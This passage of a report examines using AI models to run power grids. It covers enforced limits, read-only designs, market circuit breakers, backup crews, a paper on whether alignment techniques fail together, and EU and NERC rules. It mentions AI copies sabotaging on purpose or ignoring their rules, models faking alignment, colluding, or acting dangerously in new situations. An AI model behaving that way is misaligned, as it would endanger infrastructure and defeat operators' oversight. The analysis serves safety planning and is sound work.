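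The limit works only if separate equipment enforces it, because a faulty copy might ignore its own rules. If the copies cannot alter that equipment, the limit also protects against deliberate sabotage. It does not help when a copy fails to act. It also slows down a working copy in an emergency, so operators would have to leave the fastest responses, such as those from batteries, to simple automatic controls.

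The strictest limit is to let the AI read data but send no commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage a design in which the control network sends data out to the AI, which has no lasting access to that network. The drawback is that people or simpler machines have to do all the controlling.

Automatic halts work best where stopping is safe. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. These halts, called circuit breakers, give traders time to find out whether a fall reflects real news or faulty programs, and they work even if nobody knows what the flaw is. But they miss errors that don't move the index far enough to trigger them, such as Knight Capital's.

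A halt can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading.

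A grid cannot pause its power supply for 15 minutes. Its operator could pause the AI's commands, but a person or another system would have to take control before supply and demand drifted too far apart.

### Crews who can take over

Trained crews can handle situations that no programmer foresaw, but they are expensive. Suppose running an area by hand takes three people on duty around the clock, and each post needs five employees to cover nights, holidays and illness. Staffing all 100 areas would then take 1,500 people and, at $150,000 each, cost $225 million a year.

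Ten central crews would cost a tenth as much as a crew for each of the 100 areas, and could easily handle occasional separate failures. But if every area used the same model and all its copies failed at once, 90 areas would have nobody to run them. If the operator divided the areas equally among four models, 25 crews could cover the failure of any one model for about $56 million a year, a quarter of the cost of a crew for every area. Central crews would still need a working network to control the areas remotely.

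Crews also have to practise, or their manual skills will fade. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lack the expertise to troubleshoot a malfunctioning AI system. If every area ran by hand for one day a month, the operator would lose about 3% of the benefit of AI control, but crews would keep their skills and about three areas would always be running without the AI. No crew can respond within the second or two that a large sudden loss allows, so crews also need a simple automatic fallback to hold the grid until they can take over.

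### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Alignment techniques are training or design methods meant to make an AI system pursue its makers' intentions. They are a defence against copies that cause failures on purpose, and developers increasingly rely on several at once.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered whether one alignment technique would work when another failed. Adding more techniques, like adding more identical controllers, gives no extra protection if they all fail in the same conditions.

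The paper judges seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- developers are unwilling to pay the extra cost of safety;
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- checking work is not much easier than doing it;
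- models behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
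| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and easy to combine with current training, but they share five failure conditions, so using all three might add little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost much more, so competing companies are unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if models behave dangerously in new situations, as could every other technique in the table except Scientist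 AI.

Extreme or sudden progress could cause the three cheap techniques and debate to fail, and possibly Scientist AI too. A fast takeoff could therefore cause the techniques meant to make it safe to fail together.

A weak backup that fails under different conditions from the main technique can be more useful than a strong one that fails under the same conditions. Suppose the main technique fails 10% of the time. A backup that also fails 10% of the time, but always when the main technique does, leaves the combined failure rate at 10%. A backup that fails half the time, but independently of the main technique, cuts the combined rate to 5%.

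Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory and uncertain. They did not estimate how likely each condition is, so two techniques could share a weakness that rarely matters. The paper is also inconsistent in places. According to its table, deception and collusion are not problems for iterated amplification, but its text treats both as possible problems. The conclusion about the three cheap techniques is more secure, because they all add similar training to the same kind of model.

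### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI, including some AI in critical infrastructure. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment postponed them a few days before that date. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

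The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under draft guidelines, the infrastructure category covers only AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, and only when an officially designated "critical entity" uses it. Most systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private company could therefore put one model in all 100 areas in November 2027 and avoid the new duties until it made such a change. It is unclear whether a routine update to a new version would count as a significant change.

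The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how hard it is to distinguish high-risk AI from other AI. It lists AI that detects unusual data to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but lists AI that detects unusual data for a human operator to check as not high-risk. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also not high-risk, even though, according to the page, its errors could affect grid stability.

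The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers can achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions", including backups. The text does not require a backup to differ from the main system, so it does not rule out a second copy of the same model.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals more directly with shared suppliers, but only in finance. Before a firm signs a technology contract for an important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same one elsewhere. It must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier. The EU considered "strict caps and limits" on dependence on technology suppliers, but decided in DORA that they were not appropriate at that stage, citing the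 need to balance freedom of contract against financial stability.

DORA also lets regulators oversee suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. Regulators identified these suppliers from the registers that firms must keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They chose 19 in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sets out the criteria. The list published by PwC Legal includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank might still use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through one of the listed cloud companies.

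NERC's mandatory security standards for the North American grid currently allow no cloud service, according to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by NLR, a US national laboratory. Such a ban would protect control rooms from a cloud outage, but every operator could still install the same model on its own computers.

NERC's recent work on AI has mostly concerned data centres as customers that can suddenly disconnect from the grid. NERC (2026) gave grid companies until 3 August to answer 30 questions about their progress on its recommended measures. A separate guideline on these customers is voluntary, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. Neither document covers AI controlling the grid.

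For AI control, the voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends tests away from live equipment, safe limits and a way to return to manual control. It advises each owner separately and does not discuss what happens when many owners use the same model.

None of these rules limits how many companies or sectors may use one model. A rule that no model may run more than 25 of the 100 areas would force the operator to use at least four models, which would make losing all 100 areas at once rarer but smaller failures more common. To apply such a cap across power, transport and finance, regulators would have to know which base model is inside each product. DORA's registers are a start, but they cover only financial firms and list contracts rather than base models.
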